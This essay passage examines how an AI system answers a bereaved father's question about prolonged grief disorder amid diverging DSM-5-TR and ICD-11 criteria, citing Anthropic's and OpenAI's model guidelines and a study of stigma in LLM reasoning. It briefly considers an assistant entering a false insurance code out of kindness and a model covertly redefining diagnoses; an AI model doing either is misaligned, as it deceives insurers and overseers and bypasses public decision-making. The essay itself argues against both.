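The simplest policy is to give the answer in the official manual. An American system would tell the father that he doesn't have prolonged grief disorder. Everyone with the same symptoms would get the same answer, and anyone could check it against a published rule, which they couldn't do with a model's private judgement.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' values, gives similar reasons for Claude to have "a strong prior toward conventional, expected behavior". A model often knows little about the wider situation, can't consult colleagues, and may repeat the same mistake in many conversations. But these reasons concern what a model does more than what it tells people. The document also says that Claude's confidence should match the evidence, even when official scientific or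 government bodies take a different position.

A system following this policy in 1970 would have told a contented gay man that he had a mental disorder. A defender of the policy can reply that a system using its own judgement would probably have done no better. Most psychiatrists believed that homosexuality was an illness, and a model trained on their books and papers would have learned the same view. This is a good argument against letting a model overrule the manual freely, but it doesn't justify presenting the manual's answer as plain fact when well-informed people dispute it.

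### Naming the source

A system could instead tell the father, "You don't yet meet the DSM-5-TR criteria for prolonged grief disorder." That is true whatever anyone thinks a disorder is, and it follows Nagel's advice to make claims conditional on a definition. It also discourages the common misunderstanding that a diagnosis is a single real thing inside the patient. Aftab cites research by the psychologist Woo-kyoung Ahn and her colleagues, who found that people without clinical training are more inclined than clinicians to think this. He explains that having generalised anxiety disorder, in the DSM's sense, means only that a person's anxiety is severe and lasting enough to pass certain thresholds and harms their life. If the father hears only "you don't have a disorder", he may conclude that nothing is wrong.

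The system should name the source of its answer to the father. Askell and colleagues allow Claude to answer within a framework when the context makes the framework clear. For example, it can tell someone what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works. But the father probably doesn't know that the manuals differ, and he is asking about himself, not about what a manual says. Askell and colleagues also advise more care where an answer could do harm, as with alternative medicine.

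The main weakness of this policy is that somebody still has to choose which source to name. A system that always cites DSM-5-TR will tell the father that he doesn't qualify, and one that always cites ICD-11 will tell him that he does, though neither answer is false. Askell and colleagues say that selective emphasis and technically true statements can create a false impression. They also recommend imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message, because a model's answer works more like a policy than an individual choice. If 1,000 adults with the father's symptoms asked his question eight months after a death, the choice of manual would change the answer for all of them.

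A developer has to make this choice however the answer is worded, but can make it by following a public rule. For example, the system could cite the manual that clinicians use where the person lives, and mention another manual whenever it would give a different answer. The father could then find out why he was told "not yet", and object to the rule if he thought it was bad.

### Presenting several classifications

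If the system cites both manuals, the father learns that his diagnosis depends on where two committees set the threshold for grief. Askell and colleagues want Claude to try to represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and there is no consensus of either kind on this threshold.

A list of views can make them all look equally respectable when they aren't. If a young man asks whether being gay is a disorder, a system shouldn't tell him that DSM-II classified it as one, ICD-11 doesn't, and experts have differed. So the system needs a test for whether a dispute is still open.

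A reasonable test would have three conditions. Informed people must still hold each view, and the people the category describes must count among them. Neither view may depend on a refuted factual claim. The supporters of each view must be willing to apply their principle to other cases. The dispute over grief passes because the committees behind two current manuals disagree, neither view relies on a refuted claim, and doctors accept waiting periods for other diagnoses too.

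The view that homosexuality is a disorder fails. Hooker's study helped to refute its factual claims, and Spitzer pointed out that its supporters would also have had to call celibacy a disorder. In 1970, however, the manual and most psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a disorder. The dispute would still have counted as live, because the test for a live dispute includes the views of the people being classified. A system using that test would at least have told the contented gay man that the diagnosis was disputed.

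The test involves value judgements. A determined opponent might accept that celibacy is a disorder, and somebody has to decide who counts as informed. But a developer can publish the test so that critics can point to disputes it sorts wrongly.

The models that Song and colleagues tested on MentalBench's ambiguous cases were bad at judging when to name two diagnoses. Even a model that judged this well could overwhelm a grieving man with the history of committee decisions. Two classifications and a sentence on why they differ would be enough for him.

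### Describing the trouble without the diagnosis

A fourth policy is to answer in terms of symptoms, functioning and risk. The system could tell the father that his grief is still intense after eight months and is keeping him from working, that therapies for grief exist, and that he can ask for help now. It would also ask whether he has thought of ending his life. None of this depends on which diagnostic manual the system uses. OpenAI has done something similar in part. Its mental health taxonomy, described in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, is designed to detect signs of psychosis and mania, and weaker signals such as isolated delusions.

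This policy works only if a model can describe someone's troubles without treating them all as symptoms. Sankar, Nafar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma*, tested eight language models on short descriptions of invented people. Seven descriptions fitted conditions such as depression and schizophrenia. The eighth, "daily troubles", was about someone who gets on well with others but is sometimes worried, a little sad or unable to sleep. The models wrote out their reasoning and then answered multiple-choice questions, such as how willing they would be to have the person marry into the family. In the main version, they played an expert therapist.

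Two clinical psychologists listed stigmatising patterns, and the researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to find these patterns in the models' reasoning and rate their severity. All eight models showed more stigma in their reasoning than in their final answers. One model's reasoning accepted a woman with depression into the family because her condition was treatable, which implies that she would be less welcome if it were not. When the researchers counted only moderate or worse stigma, the gap remained for most models but largely disappeared for Meta's Llama models.

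The daily troubles case is the most relevant to grief. Earlier researchers looked only at final answers and found no stigma in it. But most of the models treated ordinary difficulties as signs of mental illness in their reasoning. Across 42 responses per model, Claude Opus 4.5 received 18 stigma tags, while others received between 40 and 58. Telling the models to answer as an everyday person instead of a therapist reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Yet playing a therapist usually made the final answers look better, so a developer who checked only those would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

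The study has some weaknesses. The model that did best on daily troubles was also the judge. It agreed closely with human annotations on a sample of 100 pieces of reasoning, but that doesn't rule out a bias towards its own. The researchers work for BetterHelp, which sells therapy with human therapists and so has a commercial interest in the faults of chatbots. The count also depends on the disputed boundary between symptoms and normal variation. Many of the tags for bipolar disorder and eating disorders were for treating moods and eating habits as symptoms when they might have been normal. But the researchers had written the descriptions to portray those disorders, and some clinicians would call treating them as symptoms recognition rather than stigma. The result for daily troubles is more convincing because hardly anyone would say that the person described is ill.

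Sankar and colleagues suggest that a model would often do better to ask a clarifying question, withhold judgement or reassure the person that the experience is normal. Before deciding that the father's absence from work is a symptom, it could ask what happens when he tries to go.

Even a model that did all this well could harm the father by leaving out the diagnosis. A diagnosis can give someone access to treatment, sick leave and other people with the same problem, and it can be a relief. He also asked a direct question, and Askell and colleagues call it "epistemic cowardice" to give a deliberately vague answer to avoid controversy. A system can avoid both problems by discussing his troubles first and then answering the diagnostic question.

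### Revising the category

The most ambitious policy is to improve the category, which philosophers call conceptual engineering. In her "ameliorative" approach, Sally Haslanger first asks what we want a concept for, then looks for the definition that best serves that purpose. In her best-known example, from 2000, the purpose was to fight injustice between the sexes, and she proposed defining women as people who are subordinated because others take them to be female.

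A system that followed this approach might decide that a grief diagnosis is meant to find people who won't recover without help. It might then drop both thresholds and, if men who stop working after a bereavement rarely improve on their own, tell the father that he has a disorder. If the American Psychiatric Association really chose twelve months for fear of a public backlash, the system's definition could well be better than the official one.

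Haslanger's proposal shows how such a revision can go wrong. The philosopher Katharine Jenkins objected in 2016 that it leaves out some transgender women, whom a feminist definition ought to include. Haslanger had argued for her definition in print, so Jenkins could answer her. If a chatbot adopted a new definition of disorder without saying so, the father and his doctor would have no argument to answer and might not notice the change.

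Scale makes this worse, because a widely used model could in effect change the threshold for a whole country, whereas a psychiatrist with a private six-month rule affects only her own patients. The model would do so without a vote, a committee or anything else that might give people reason to accept the change. Askell and colleagues worry that a model nudging people towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

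It would be wasteful to ignore what a model has found in a million records, so the model's developer could send the evidence to the committees that revise the manuals, which already accept proposals from outsiders. If the father asks for the system's own view, it can give one, as long as it makes clear that this is an opinion and not a diagnosis.

One short answer can combine several of these policies. The system might tell the father that what he describes sounds very hard, and that not being able to work is reason enough to see someone now. It could add that he would probably meet many countries' criteria for prolonged grief disorder, but that American clinicians usually wait until a year after the death, because experts chose different cut-offs. It should then ask whether he is safe and whether he has other symptoms that might point to depression.

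### When the form accepts only a code

Now suppose the father's psychologist asks the assistant to fill in an insurance claim for grief therapy. The form has one field for the diagnosis and accepts only ICD-10-CM codes. The code for prolonged grief disorder is F43.81.

| Policy | Result on the form |
|---|---|
| Defer to DSM-5-TR | No F43.81 for another four months |
| Name the source | No room to state whose criteria he meets |
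| Present several classifications | Room for only one answer |
| Describe the trouble | At best Z63.4, for the death of a family member, which insurers often won't pay for on its own |
| Revise the category | F43.81, under a definition that the insurer doesn't use |

The careful wording that worked in conversation doesn't help here, because the insurer will interpret the code by its own rules. Entering F43.81 amounts to telling the insurer that he meets its criteria, so the assistant should find out which criteria the policy uses. The code is accurate if the policy uses ICD-11's criteria, but he doesn't yet qualify under DSM-5-TR's.

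The psychologist should also check whether he meets the criteria for another diagnosis. He might have major depression, which DSM-5-TR allows clinicians to diagnose soon after a death, or an adjustment disorder, a broader diagnosis for distress out of proportion to an event. Using either code would be honest if he had the condition, but not if the assistant had picked it because insurers pay for it.

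If no diagnosis fits, entering F43.81 would be a false statement, though there is a case for doing it because the father is suffering, four months is a long time, and some kind-hearted clinicians would bend the rule. A clinician who does this takes responsibility for one patient and can be asked to explain herself, but an assistant that did it would make the same false statement for every patient like him, and the false codes could end up in another model's training data. Askell and colleagues recommend raising concerns or declining to continue rather than taking more drastic steps.

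The assistant can still tell the psychologist that the refusal depends on the choice of manual, draft an appeal that describes his symptoms and cites ICD-11, and work out the date he would qualify. It can also save the symptoms, the manual and its edition in his record, so that the next clinician sees more than an empty field.

### Weighing moral views

In conversation the system has more freedom, and it may be unsure which value judgement is right. Some philosophers, including William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord in their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that people should handle such uncertainty much as they handle uncertainty about facts, by considering how bad each option would be on each moral view, weighting that by how likely the view is to be right, and choosing the option with the lowest total.

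Suppose the system gives a 30% probability to the view that grief like the father's is an illness that medicine ought to treat, and 70% to the view that it is a normal part of life. The numbers below measure harm in invented units.

| Option | Harm if it is an illness (30%) | Harm if it is normal (70%) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call it a disorder | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Call it normal grief | 10 | 0 | 3.0 |
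| Offer help and leave the label open | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 |

By the system's estimate, the grief is probably normal, but calling it normal is the worst option because the harm would be so great if that were wrong. The best option is to offer help without insisting on a label. The arithmetic is the same as for inductive risk. The important difference is that no later event will show whether grief like this ought to count as an illness, whereas a doctor who is unsure whether a patient will recover eventually finds out.

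The hardest problem is finding a common unit. Someone who holds the second view might say that the harms of medicalising grief should score much higher than they do in the table. If we multiply the harms in that view's column by five, calling it a disorder scores 7, and calling it normal still scores 3. The third option scores 2.05 and remains the best, but the other two have changed places. Neither moral view provides a way to convert its units into the other's, and some moral views don't measure harm at all.

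An extreme view can also dominate the result, even at a low probability. Suppose the system gives a 1% probability to the view that any psychiatric label is a catastrophe, with a harm of 1,000. That adds 10 to the score for calling the condition a disorder, which is more than everything else in the original table. The system could ignore views below some minimum probability, but someone would have to choose the minimum. It is unclear where the probabilities should come from, and whether to use this method at all is disputed.

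One alternative is to act on the most probable view, which here means calling the grief normal and accepting a 30% chance of a serious mistake. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested another, which is to imagine a parliament where each view has seats in proportion to its probability and the delegates bargain. Here the delegates would probably agree to leave the label open, though the proposal has no exact rules for the bargaining.

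A calculation like this is better used to check whether an answer is safe under several views than to decide what the father hears. Letting it decide that out of his sight would be a mistake, because whoever set the numbers would have made the value judgement for him. The system can also ask him how he would feel about having a diagnosis. His answer is better evidence than a developer's guess about how much a label would hurt or help him, though it won't settle whether grief is an illness.

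### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to treat the proper handling of moral uncertainty as an ethical challenge in itself, for which they give no formula. They also ask it to take moral intuitions seriously even when no theory justifies them. On controversial subjects, they want it to be even-handed, prefer neutral terms and generally avoid unsolicited political opinions, but also to disagree with experts when it has good reason to. This suggests that Claude should explain both thresholds fairly to the father and still tell him plainly that he should seek help.

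OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version on 29 October 2026. It is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, and that supporting agency means helping people understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes following relevant professional norms, which in the father's case could be a reason to give the official criteria some weight.

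OpenAI is warier than Anthropic of letting a model act on its own idea of what is good. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that if models obeyed only the instructions they judged good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It adds that greater intelligence alone doesn't show which trade-offs to make between values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage from the October version warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". That warning counts against a model revising a diagnosis on a patient's behalf, however good its reasons.

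Mowshowitz sees the Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's document as an attempt to shape character. Rules are easier to check, but they need good examples, and he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A disputed diagnosis is one of those difficult cases. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record work on a related problem, an August change that clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The question "Do I have a disorder?" presupposes that there is one agreed answer.

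The two companies' rules might also differ in what they let an insurer do. An insurer might, for example, build a chatbot and instruct it to discuss only DSM-5-TR. Under Anthropic's rules, businesses may restrict the topics Claude discusses, but may not have it give users false information that could deceive them. So Claude could decline to discuss ICD-11, but it couldn't tell the father that no psychiatrist would diagnose him.

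At OpenAI, truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can change. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* (Mowshowitz) already listed an objective point of view as a default at this level in early 2025. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec lets users or developers override such defaults, within limits set by higher rules (OpenAI, 2025). In principle, this gives the insurer more room to slant the answer if its instructions do so openly, but the father might never see those instructions.

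Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, and the stigma study supports this. To check whether the public shares its aims, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries in 2025 to judge model behaviour on value-sensitive subjects. Where their preferences differed from the Model Spec, the company clarified or updated some passages but left others unchanged because revising them raised practical problems. The sample did not represent the world's population, since everyone in it could read English and about a third lived in the United States. Majority opinion is also a poor guide to diagnosis, because the people a category describes are usually a minority and have the most to lose if it is wrong.
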